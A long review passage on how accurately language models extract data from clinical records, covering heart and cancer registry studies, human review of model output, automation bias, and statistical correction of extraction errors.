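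The models also had help finding the relevant documents. Matheson and colleagues ran a pilot at another hospital, with three patients and a different heart registry, in which the model listed every document that might answer each question. Abstractors then used the lists to decide which documents the model would see in the main test. Questions about discharge status, for example, came with discharge summaries only. The model therefore scored 87% on documents that people had selected for it, although the largest group of questions came with nearly all the clinical notes.

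Overall accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally and 84.0% when every question did. The first figure is higher because questions that apply to nearly every patient, such as sex or diabetes, tend to be easy and contribute 25 answers each. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers averaged 91.5%, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68% to bring the per-question average down to 84.0%. These rarer questions make up a third of the form but a much smaller share of the answers, so they hardly affect the 89.6% figure, though they may be the only questions that matter to a researcher studying an uncommon complication.

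The table covers the 157 common questions and leaves out the rarer ones, on which the models did worse.

| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient leave with a given drug? | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Condition present or absent | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Sex | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Weight | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
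| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the catheterization | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Event timing | Time of arrival at the hospital | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The models made no mistakes on 61 of the 157 questions, including those about date of birth, diabetes and high blood pressure. But they correctly identified the reason for the catheterization in only 12% of patients and the time of arrival in 20%. The average of 89.6% is a poor guide to accuracy on either group of variables, and a project that needed the second group would get mostly wrong data.

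The study's main finding is the decline from one category to the next. The study used the newer model on the hard questions, so a weaker model does not explain the decline. The difference might well have been larger if the study had used the same model throughout.

The figure for event timing is much less reliable because it rests on four questions and about 100 answers. The models also had to search the entire record, with no shortlist, for the times of arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure, so the low score reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the amount of text. The scoring allowed no margin of error, so a time that was ten minutes off counted the same as one on the wrong day. With 25 patients, each individual score is also imprecise. Five correct arrival times out of 25 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 9% to 39%.

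Another possible explanation is that the hard questions have no single right answer. Matheson and colleagues did not record how often the abstractors disagreed in each category, but overall the abstractors disagreed on two percent of 4,214 answers, or about 84. Even if all 84 had fallen in the two hardest categories, the abstractors would have disagreed on roughly one answer in seven there, while the models were wrong on about one in four.

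Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Carta employs both the abstractors who wrote the reference answers and the engineers who built the test, so it is hard to say which result would have suited it better.

### A cancer registry with nearly 6,000 patients

Fuchs and colleagues had far more patients but asked fewer questions about each. Their North Carolina study included 5,939 people with cancer of the breast, lung, prostate, liver, colon, uterus or ovary. They judged five models against the hospital registry's entries.

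The three better models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The best F1 scores for grade, stage and laterality were around 0.8. Variables with many more permitted codes, such as exact tumour site or the number of lymph nodes removed, averaged about 0.77. Choosing from 96 codes was hardly more difficult than choosing from nine. The prompt explained what the codes meant, which may be why these results look so much better than the coding scores on BRIDGE.

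Dates were the weak point. The better models gave the exact date of diagnosis for only about 55% of patients, and did about as well on the date of first treatment. Allowing 30 days either way raised the figure to about 85%, but that margin is too loose for a study of delays. Measuring the days between diagnosis and treatment requires both dates to be right. If the errors were independent, both would be right for about 30% of patients. Errors probably cluster in the same charts, which would raise the share, but it can't exceed about 55%.

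Fuchs and colleagues got these results under conditions that a working registry would not have, because they built their date window for reports around the registry's own diagnosis date. The window removed reports of old scans, earlier scares and much of the later treatment, whose dates a model might have picked by mistake. Together with the limit to five types of report, it cut 1.69 million reports to about 304,000, so the models never saw 82% of them.

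The choice of patients also helped the models score well. Everyone in the study had been diagnosed and first treated within the same health system, so their records should have contained the necessary documents. Nobody had an earlier cancer in the hospital's registry. Fuchs and colleagues also scored each variable only for patients whose text fit within the input limits of all five models, which excluded the longest records.

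Other features of the study may have made the models look worse than they are. The study used one set of human answers and did not measure how often two registrars would agree, and the date of a cancer diagnosis is known to vary with the source. Fuchs and colleagues also suspect that many dates were in the reports' metadata (the filing information) rather than the text. If so, the models were not given those dates, and a hospital could fix some of the errors by printing the date at the top of every report before sending it to the model.

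The two registry studies differ in almost every detail, including the disease, the models, the number of patients and how they chose documents, but in both the models had trouble with dates. Both also found variables that the models handled well, so neither supports the idea that models fail on real records in general. But a score of 97% for tumour stage in a pathology report is no reason to expect a similar score for the date of first treatment.

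### Why a whole record is harder than a note

Most of the text that looks relevant in a whole record does not help answer the question. In the heart registry pilot, a typical question about a patient's medical history had 89 candidate documents, and the model classified fewer than half of them as usable for an answer. One patient had about 157 candidates per history question and another had 25, so a system that works well on one chart may perform poorly on the next.

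The useful documents may also contradict each other. A patient's arrival time can appear in the triage note, the ambulance crew's handover and the nurse's admission form, with a different time in each. Each records a different moment, so none is exactly a mistake, but the abstractor has to know which one the registry requires. Past heart attacks cause a similar problem, because a patient may report one that no test ever confirmed. The models answered the question about past heart attacks correctly for 68% of patients, compared with 100% for diabetes and high blood pressure, which look like the same kind of question.

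Other variables can only be determined by combining several documents, like the successive breast operations that Claude often failed to combine in the Korean study. People can reconcile conflicting documents by rereading them or asking a colleague, as the heart registry abstractors did when they disagreed.

Length adds to the difficulty. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the histories of 100 patients, who averaged about 30 hospital admissions. The histories were conversations between doctors and patients, based on MIMIC records. Each was roughly 35,000 tokens long, which should fit comfortably in a current model's context window. The median patient record in North Carolina was about the same length after all the filtering.

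Akinrele and colleagues asked the same 1,000 questions under five conditions. The model got the full history in one condition and only the most recent admissions in another. The other three used retrieval, in which software searches the history first and passes on only what seems relevant. The first retrieval version cut the history into overlapping chunks, converted each chunk and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept the chunks closest to the question. The second searched in the same way through short facts that a small model had extracted from each admission beforehand. The third combined the two.

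The model generally answered most accurately when it was given chunks of the original text found by search, with or without the extracted facts, although it then saw much less of the history. Giving it only the recent admissions worked worst when the evidence was old. Giving it the full history was usually not the best option, even though the full history always contained the answer.

### Whether newer models and better search close the gap

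Defenders of automatic extraction can reasonably reply that if the difficulty lies in finding the right passages, better search should reduce it, and better models should make fewer mistakes with the passages found. The result from Akinrele and colleagues supports the claim about search. So does the Stanford breast cancer study, in which software searched very large charts and the best model still nearly always agreed with an oncologist on recurrence and HER2 status.

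A model with a good search system can therefore be accurate on long records. But oncologists tend to repeat recurrence and HER2 status in note after note, so a search that misses one mention will probably find another. The same system was weaker at reconstructing lines of therapy, where a single missed note can change the answer. Its 90-day tolerance for dates was also far looser than the standard in either registry study. The Stanford and registry results are compatible when one compares similar variables.

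Human knowledge also enters through search. At Stanford and Flatiron, as in the heart registry study, people decided where the software or the model should look. This is sensible engineering, and a hospital only has to do it once for each variable. But the reported accuracy is for the whole system, including those choices, and may not hold at a hospital that files its notes differently.

The newest models are clearly better at related work. On Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), the paperwork benchmark mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first at the end of October 2026 with 91.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 86.7% earlier in the year, so the newer version made about a third fewer errors. Long documents are also less of an obstacle than they were. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including LongHealth, which is based on long patient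 records. The large open models answered about 87% of the LongHealth questions correctly, and the smallest models answered 57% to 70%.

Neither MedScribe nor LongHealth is a good substitute for chart abstraction. MedScribe covers helping doctors with administrative documents, and Warner and colleagues class LongHealth among the simple tests. The top zero-shot score on the BRIDGE leaderboard has risen by only two points since the original paper, but the leading entries do not include the newest commercial models, so the small rise is not evidence of how those models perform.

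The registry studies have the opposite weakness, because they tested the right task with models that are no longer the best. Fuchs and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the heart registry study used Sonnet 4.6, while Sonnet 5.5 was already third on the MedScribe table in October. A current model would probably improve on 55% for exact dates and 62% for event timing, so those figures don't show the limit of what AI can do. Neither study tested the newer models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

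Clearer instructions may fix some of the errors without a better model. A model that gives the wrong reason for a catheterization in 22 of 25 patients is probably applying the registry's definition in a consistent but mistaken way, rather than overlooking the evidence each time. Matheson and colleagues used the registry's wording unchanged. McPhaul and colleagues rewrote their instructions after studying the errors on a separate set of reports, and accuracy on that set rose from 85.9% to 92.1%. Adding a paragraph on how the registry defines each reason, or on which recorded time counts as arrival, might improve accuracy on the worst questions more than a year of progress in the models would.

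Other errors will be harder to remove, such as those caused by documents missing from the record. Models also tend to answer questions even when the record does not contain the answer. Akinrele and colleagues included 286 questions built on a false premise, and a good score on the ordinary questions did not guarantee that a model would reject the false premises. In the heart registry study, the models declined to answer only 4.9% of the timing questions, despite getting 38% wrong, which makes it harder to pick out doubtful answers for a person to check.

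A fairly simple experiment would show how many errors come from failing to find the right documents and how many from misinterpreting them. Researchers could ask the same model the same registry questions twice, once with the documents an abstractor had chosen and once with the complete chart. If accuracy barely changed, the remaining errors would come from the definitions or the model's reasoning, and better retrieval would not help much. Neither registry study included this comparison.

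## The case for having people check what the model extracts

A trained person would have spotted many of the errors in the registry studies. An abstractor knows which arrival time the heart registry requires, and a surgeon knows that two operations belong in one patient's history. Supporters of human review therefore want the model to search the chart and draft the answers, and a person to check them before anyone uses the data. They expect the two together to do better than either alone, because people tend to overlook facts in long charts while models tend to misapply definitions. They also expect the review to be quick, since checking a value against a quoted sentence takes less time than finding the sentence. Companies already sell such services. In November 2026, for example, TriNetX (2026), which supplies health data to researchers, launched a service that extracts facts from clinical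 notes and has people validate them.

"Human review" can mean three quite different arrangements:

- **Full review.** The model fills in every variable and quotes its source, and a person accepts or corrects each value.
- **Selective review.** A person checks only the values that the model seems unsure of, and the rest go straight into the database.
- **Audit.** A person checks a random sample to find out how often the model is wrong. Errors outside the sample stay in the data, though a bad result may lead the team to rewrite a prompt or drop a variable.

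Most of the direct evidence comes from full review.

### Two tests of full review

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, published in August 2026, describes a test at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. Junior doctors there had built a database by hand to study bowel cancer in people with Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis, and the researchers tried to recreate it with a model. They developed their prompts on 150 patients and tested the system on 38 others, leaving out unusually long and short records. The median patient in the test had 279 notes.

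The model was MedGemma 3, an open medical model from Google, which ran on the hospital's own computers. It read the notes in pieces and returned a value, a quotation and a note number for each variable it found. Fixed rules then merged the answers from different notes. A second pass included follow-up questions only where they applied, so it skipped questions about cancer treatment for patients with no history of cancer.

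Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed 10 patients' charts in the ordinary way and corrected the model's answers for another 10. They made the corrections on a screen that showed each value beside a timeline of its source notes, and one click opened the note with the relevant passage highlighted.

Accuracy was 68% by hand (142 of 207 values) and 89% with the model (185 of 207). The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The model helped most with facts scattered over several notes and made little difference to obvious ones, such as smoking history. Finding the date of diagnosis took about 65 seconds by hand and 13 with the model.

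The gain in accuracy is large, but four reviewers and 38 patients are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 10 to 32 points, and it is probably too narrow, because errors in the same chart or by the same reviewer tend to go together. A single experienced clinician wrote the reference answers. As a check, the researchers looked at values on which independent reviewers agreed with each other, and the clinician's answer matched theirs 81% of the time. (The paper's discussion gives a different result, a match in every case where two manual reviewers agreed.)

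The manual reviewers also worked very fast, spending 9.4 minutes on 279 notes, or about two seconds each, so they must have searched for likely documents and skipped the rest. A registry that gives its abstractors an hour per case should do better than 68%, though it would cost much more.

It is also unclear how much human review added to the model's accuracy. MedGemma alone averaged 69.3%, and accuracy with human review was 89%, but these figures cover different sets of variables. The 69.3% is an average over 12 variables, three of which count as 0% because the model returned no values for them. The model averaged about 92% on the other nine. The study therefore shows that a hurried clinician does better with the model than without it, but it can't show how much the clinician improved on the model.

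A second study comes closer to answering that question. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026) looked for skin reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that lift restraints on the patient's immune system. These reactions are hard to identify from notes because a rash can have many causes and its timing matters. Two reviewers manually reviewed the notes of 160 patients. Two others saw GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdict with the excerpts behind it, and could accept or change it. None of the four was a dermatologist, but all were trained for the task. A dermatologist who specializes in cancer patients supplied the reference answers.

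| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers by hand | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Two reviewers with GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o alone, on 100 patients | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The reviewers who used the model did better than either the model alone or the manual reviewers. Their F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for manual review. But each group had only two people, so one unusually careful reviewer could account for much of the difference.

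The assisted reviewers also agreed with each other more often, on 92.6% of patients instead of 76.5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.50 to 0.82. But two people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so a registry can't treat high agreement between assisted reviewers as a sign of accuracy.

Lu and colleagues measured time only by asking the reviewers afterwards. They say the model saved about half the time, but the reviewers estimated 15 minutes by hand and 10 with the model, a saving of a third.

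### Screening patients for clinical trials

Staff recruiting for a clinical trial read charts to see who meets its entry criteria, which is much like building a cohort. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a 2025 test of model assistance that was far larger than the two studies above. Researchers at the Boston health system randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to a language-model tool called RECTIFIER. The tool checked each patient's notes against the criteria, and staff then quickly reviewed the charts of those it flagged as eligible.

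Over a set period, the tool and its reviewers found 458 eligible patients (20.4% of their group), while manual screeners found 284 (12.7% of theirs), according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. The recruiters who phoned the patients did not know which method had selected them. They enrolled 35 patients from the tool's group (7.6% of those eligible) and 19 from the other (6.7%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the tool's longer list contained more unsuitable people.

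Unlike in a full review, staff checked only the charts the tool had accepted. This is sensible for recruitment, because a trial needs to find enough eligible patients quickly but doesn't need to find all of them. A registry that used the same design would undercount its cases by however many the model missed.

The rejections were probably fairly reliable here. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes an earlier test in which RECTIFIER's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. Three of the trial's researchers hold shares in a related company, AIwithCare.

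A randomized study of cancer trials compared people alone, a model alone, and people with a model. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that people with a model were the most accurate and the model alone was the least. The model helped most with tumour markers and cancer stage. But it did not significantly shorten the review, and the researchers warned that relying too heavily on its output could introduce bias. The institute's account gives no accuracy figures. The company Mendel.ai paid for the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

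The time saved ranges from nothing significant at Winship to more than 60% at Mount Sinai. Another tool, TrialGPT, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work. The difference probably depends on how much of the job is searching rather than judgment. A quotation with a link removes most of the search, but a reviewer deciding whether a drug caused a rash must still read the text around the quotation.

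### Errors that reviewers accept

The main objection to human review is that people may approve wrong answers because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. The clearest medical estimate in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

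Those suggestions were wrong nearly a third of the time, and the radiologists still followed many of them. An extraction model that is right 95% of the time gives reviewers even less reason to stay alert.

A quoted source can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though it is meant to help people check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%). The physicians judged whether a source supported the advice, so part of the change may reflect people accepting what they already found convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a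 review of medical education, also finds that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some and count how many they find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published results. In one experiment, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

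Other results are much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses from lung tissue with a model's help. That help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of cases and reduced accuracy in only 0.6%. The ratio of about 15 to 1 is reassuring, but it depends partly on how rarely the model was wrong. Human review also reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology. However, a misheard word is often easier to spot than a wrong date of surgery, because it makes the sentence nonsensical.

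None of these experiments tested chart abstraction, where checking is sometimes easier. If the model returns a performance status of 1 and the quotation reads "ECOG 1", the reviewer is very unlikely to make a mistake. The same check would expose an invented value, because the notes would contain no genuine passage to quote. Checking the quotation works much less well when it is real but comes from the wrong document, or when the registry defines the variable in an unexpected way. For example, "history of heart attack" may not be enough to determine the variable's value, and the reviewer can't see why without knowing the registry's rule and perhaps opening other notes.

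Quoted sources should therefore help most with the variables that models already extract well. For harder variables, such as the reason for a catheterization or the date of first treatment, the result depends much more on who the reviewer is and how much time they have.

### Errors that reviewers never see

A reviewer who sees only what the model found can't correct what it missed. The Mount Sinai screen gave reviewers nothing to check when the model overlooked a value, and *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* lists a way to add missing values as future work.

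How serious an omission is depends on the variable. Every patient has a date of diagnosis, so a reviewer can spot an empty field and fill it. Omissions from a list are harder to notice. Five cancer drugs with five correct quotations look complete even if the patient took six. Missing progression events, operations and other illnesses are also hard to spot, because "none found" is often the right answer.

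People do not seem especially likely to miss omissions. In the experiment with patient messages, physicians caught missing information about as often as wrong information, though they caught neither very often. *CARE* (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, tested software that highlights possible omissions in medical summaries. Clinicians in that study who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. All three clinicians found more omissions with the highlights than without them, and they had marked only about half of the highlighted passages on their own.

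Having another model do the checking could save the reviewer's time, but models are much worse at noticing missing facts than added or changed ones. Fox and colleagues made altered copies of medical consultation notes, removing a fact from some and adding or changing a fact in others. They then had a model check each original and altered note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the checker, the chance that it scored the altered note below the original (50% if it guessed at random) was 79% to 94% for added or changed facts and 50% to 63% for missing ones.

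Rewording the request helped little. The checker improved when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. Abstraction projects can use the same method by asking a separate question about each possible drug or operation instead of asking for "all treatments". This requires many more questions, but each one costs little to run.

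A model used as a checker can also miss obvious errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published papers and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and gave page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but a team that wants to replace its human reviewer with a model should run this kind of test first.

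### Choosing which values to check

Selective review, in which people check only the values the model marks as doubtful, saves the most labour, but it works only if the model's errors are concentrated among those values. There are three common signals of doubt.

The simplest way to choose which answers people should check is to prompt the model for a confidence score with each answer, say from 0 to 100. The scores are useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. If a model reports 95 for nearly everything, the team can't use the scores to choose, even if exactly 95% of the answers are right.

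Comparing repeated runs takes more computing. Models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a value that changes between runs is worth checking. A team can also compare answers from two different models. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked claims about European heart guidelines and accepted 14,274 of them, but a second model disputed some of these. When an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the models' verdicts, 27.3% of the disputed ones were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. There were only five errors, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but errors were clearly more common among the disputed claims.

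Agreement between runs is less informative when they all make the same mistake. Fox and colleagues ran their checker eight times instead of once, and its score on missing facts rose only from 0.585 to 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. Different models can share errors too, especially if they are given the same extracts, as the models in the Stanford breast cancer study were. A misleading definition in the prompt will also push every run toward the same error.

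Abstention lets the model determine when to decline to answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) argues that a model should pass unusual cases to a person but rarely decline ordinary ones, since each refusal reduces the time saved. So far, models seem to decline too seldom. In the heart registry study, they were allowed to abstain and did so on 1% of answers, while getting 9% wrong.

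Fixed rules can replace the model's own confidence as the way to flag cases for a person to check. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes software that classifies cancer patients as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If a required fact is missing or unclear, the software emails the investigator, and a language model extracts the fact from the reply so that the rules can classify the patient again. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases. Rules like these catch gaps in the record, but not a wrong value that the model gives with a plausible source.

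The team has to choose a cutoff for any signal, and one that works on test data may fail on real notes. The best checker that Fox and colleagues built gave nearly all of their intact test notes a perfect 10, so they flagged anything lower. When they applied the same rule to notes from commercial transcription products, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of these alarms may have been real omissions that nobody had confirmed, but a reviewer would still have had to check nearly half of the apparently sound notes. The rate ranged from 30% to 71% across products. A hospital therefore needs to set the cutoff on its own notes and check it again when it changes its model or the way its doctors write.

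### How many errors each design leaves

To compare the designs, suppose a model has filled in 10,000 values and 1,000 of them are wrong. The 1,000 values it is least certain about contain 400 of the errors, four times as many as a random 1,000 would. Suppose also reviewers catch and fix 90% of the errors in a short list but only 80% when they have to check everything.

| Design | Values checked | Errors fixed | Errors left |
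|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Audit of a random sample | 1,000 | 90 | 910 |
| Selective review | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |

Selective review fixes 36 errors for every 100 values checked, compared with eight for full review, so it fixes far more errors per hour of work. But it leaves more than three times as many errors as full review, because the model gave 600 wrong values with high confidence, and nobody checked them.

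Full review leaves fewer errors than selective review if reviewers catch more than 36% of the errors they see, but the physicians who reviewed the patient messages caught a third at best. At that rate, full review would leave at least 667 errors, slightly more than selective review, and take ten times the work. This assumes that reviewers stay alert when they check only a short list of doubtful values. If they caught only a third of the errors there too, selective review would leave 867. A team can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the values it sends to reviewers and removing those errors afterwards.

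Reviewers can't correct omissions if the screen shows them only what the model found. If 300 of the 1,000 errors are omissions, full review can fix 80% of the other 700, which leaves 440 errors instead of 200. Reviewers may also change values that were right. If they do this to 1% of the 9,000 correct values, they add 90 new errors.

Checking also uses up some of the time the model saves. In the study of esophageal disease described earlier, the model had saved as much time as it took to develop after about 180 to 320 records if nobody checked the answers. If people reviewed every record and saved the same share of time as at Mount Sinai, it would take about 290 to 520 records. A hospital with a few thousand patients would still save much more time than the development took.

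Checking every record is harder to justify for very large datasets. Flatiron's prostate cancer dataset covers 373,524 patients. Checking them all would take about 22,000 hours at the Mount Sinai pace of 3.6 minutes per patient, or 62,000 hours at the skin reaction study's pace of 10 minutes. That is a year's work for 11 to 31 people. Reading the charts by hand would take much longer, but the time needed is still enough to make selective review or an audit attractive.

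An audit fixes few errors, but it gives an estimate of how many there are. In the example, the reviewer finds 90 errors in a random 1,000 values and concludes that about 9% of the data is wrong, a little below the true 10% because the reviewer missed some. Selective review can't provide this estimate, because the team chose the values for being doubtful. Forty percent of them are wrong, compared with 6.7% of the 9,000 values that go into the database unchecked. A team that uses selective review therefore also needs to check a random sample of the values the model was confident about.

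## The case for measuring extraction errors and correcting for them

An audit leaves most errors in the data but shows roughly how many there are, and some researchers consider that enough. They treat a language model as an imperfect instrument whose errors can be measured and corrected for, like a scale known to read two kilos heavy. The model reads every chart, people check a sample of its answers, and the researcher uses the errors they find to adjust the study's results. This leaves the individual database entries uncorrected but adjusts the published estimate, such as a prevalence, a difference between two groups or a hazard ratio.

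### From the observed count to the true one

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity answers "yes" for 135 of them, so the condition appears to affect 13.5% of patients instead of 10%. The "yes" answers are the cases that the model finds plus the healthy patients that it wrongly flags:

observed prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

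The same equation appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which deals with models that grade other models' answers. A researcher who knows both error rates can solve it for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. The researcher gets the right count without knowing which 45 patients the model wrongly flagged.

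The formula is much less reliable when the condition is rare. If only 1% of patients have it, the same model flags 5.85% of them, and most of those are false positives. If the validation sample puts specificity at 94% instead of the true 95%, the estimate for the common condition falls from 10% to 8.9%, while the estimate for the rare one falls from 1% to an impossible value slightly below zero.

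### How random errors weaken a comparison

Most studies compare groups. Suppose that 30% of patients with the condition die within five years, compared with 10% of the others, a difference of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the extraction error is non-differential, meaning that among patients with the same true value, it does not depend on the outcome. The 135 patients whom the model flags include 90 with a 30% risk and 45 with a 10% risk, so 23.3% of them die. Among the other 865, who include the 10 missed cases, 10.2% die. The researcher therefore measures a difference of 13.1 points instead of 20.

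The difference always shrinks by the same factor, PPV + NPV − 1. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients the model rules out who do not have the condition. In the example, the factor is 0.667 + 0.988 − 1, or about 0.66. The study loses about a third of the effect even though the model is right about 94.5% of patients.

The next table shows how the factor changes with prevalence when sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%.

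| True prevalence | Accuracy | PPV | NPV | Share of the true difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 98.8% | 66% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 26.9% | 99.8% | 27% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 15.4% | 99.9% | 15% |

At 1% prevalence, PPV is only about 15% and the study loses most of the effect, even though accuracy is 95%. Model extraction is also most promising for rare conditions.

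Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits the shrinkage rule to a 1973 paper by Aigner and gives a real example in which a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. In the group where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly labelled only 0.3% of non-remote postings as remote (10 of 3,502). But it labelled only 26 postings as remote in all, so those 10 errors made up 38% of them.

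The factor is different when the model extracts the outcome instead of the characteristic that defines the groups. Suppose a side effect occurs in 20% of patients on one drug and 10% on another, but the model's extractions give rates of 22% and 13.5%. The difference falls from 10 to 8.5 percentage points, because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.85. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.63. With perfect specificity, the ratio would stay at 2 as long as the model missed the same share of cases in both groups. A researcher who wants a ratio should therefore worry more about false positives than about missed cases.

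Errors also add up across variables. A cohort might require a given diagnosis, stage, tumour marker, treatment and performance status. If a model is 95% accurate on each of these and the errors are independent, all five are right for only 77% of patients. Real errors probably cluster in difficult charts, which would raise that share, but it can't exceed 95%. Some mistakes do no harm, because a patient who fails two criteria stays out of the cohort even if the model gets one of them wrong. But a patient who meets all five is wrongly excluded if the model makes a single mistake.

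### Errors that depend on the outcome

Random errors usually hide an effect, but differential errors, which depend on the outcome, can create a false one. For example, patients who are dying tend to spend more time in hospital and have longer charts, which give a model more chances both to find a condition and to misread something else as that condition.

Suppose the condition has no effect on mortality, and 20% of patients die whether or not they have it. The model finds 95% of cases among patients who die and 85% among survivors, with false-positive rates of 10% and 2.5%, respectively.

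| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the model finds | 19 of 20 | 68 of 80 |
| Non-cases that it wrongly flags | 18 of 180 | 18 of 720 |
| All patients flagged | 37 of 200 | 86 of 800 |

Of the 123 patients flagged, 37 (30%) died, compared with 163 (19%) of the 877 others. A condition with no effect now appears to raise the death rate by more than half, even though the model's accuracy is 95.1%, slightly higher than in the original example. The same errors can also make a real effect appear reversed. If the condition lowered the death rate from 20% to 15%, the extracted data would still show about 26% of flagged patients dying, compared with 19% of the others.

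Farahat found errors of this kind in a zero-shot model's labels for 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model caught remote jobs when a short posting said so at the top, but often missed them when a long posting mentioned it once. Longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. As a result, the study understated the extra pay for remote work by nearly 40%. About two-thirds of that bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

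The usual quality check would not have revealed the problem. When the model labeled a job remote, it was right about 95% of the time, judging by the text of the posting, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. A larger dataset would not have helped, because it would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Medical notes have the same feature, since sicker patients have longer notes. Researchers can remove one source of the problem by giving the model only notes written before follow-up begins, which keeps later outcomes out of its input. Differences in length and detail that already exist at that point would remain.

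Models also differ in which patients they make mistakes about. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) considers a model that reads patients' notes for a side effect such as a rash. If the model makes more mistakes for patients on one drug than for those on the other, the comparison of the drugs will be biased, and a model with a different pattern of mistakes may give a different answer.

A study of immune-related side effects in cancer patients shows how wrong a result based on unchecked variables can be, although its variables came from diagnosis codes instead of a language model. Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, used the records of 1,026 patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors to test whether those who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to develop these side effects. They compared how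 fast the side effects occurred in the two groups, using a hazard ratio. The coded data gave a ratio of 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09), an apparently clear increase in risk. Chart review of every patient gave 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), or no clear association.

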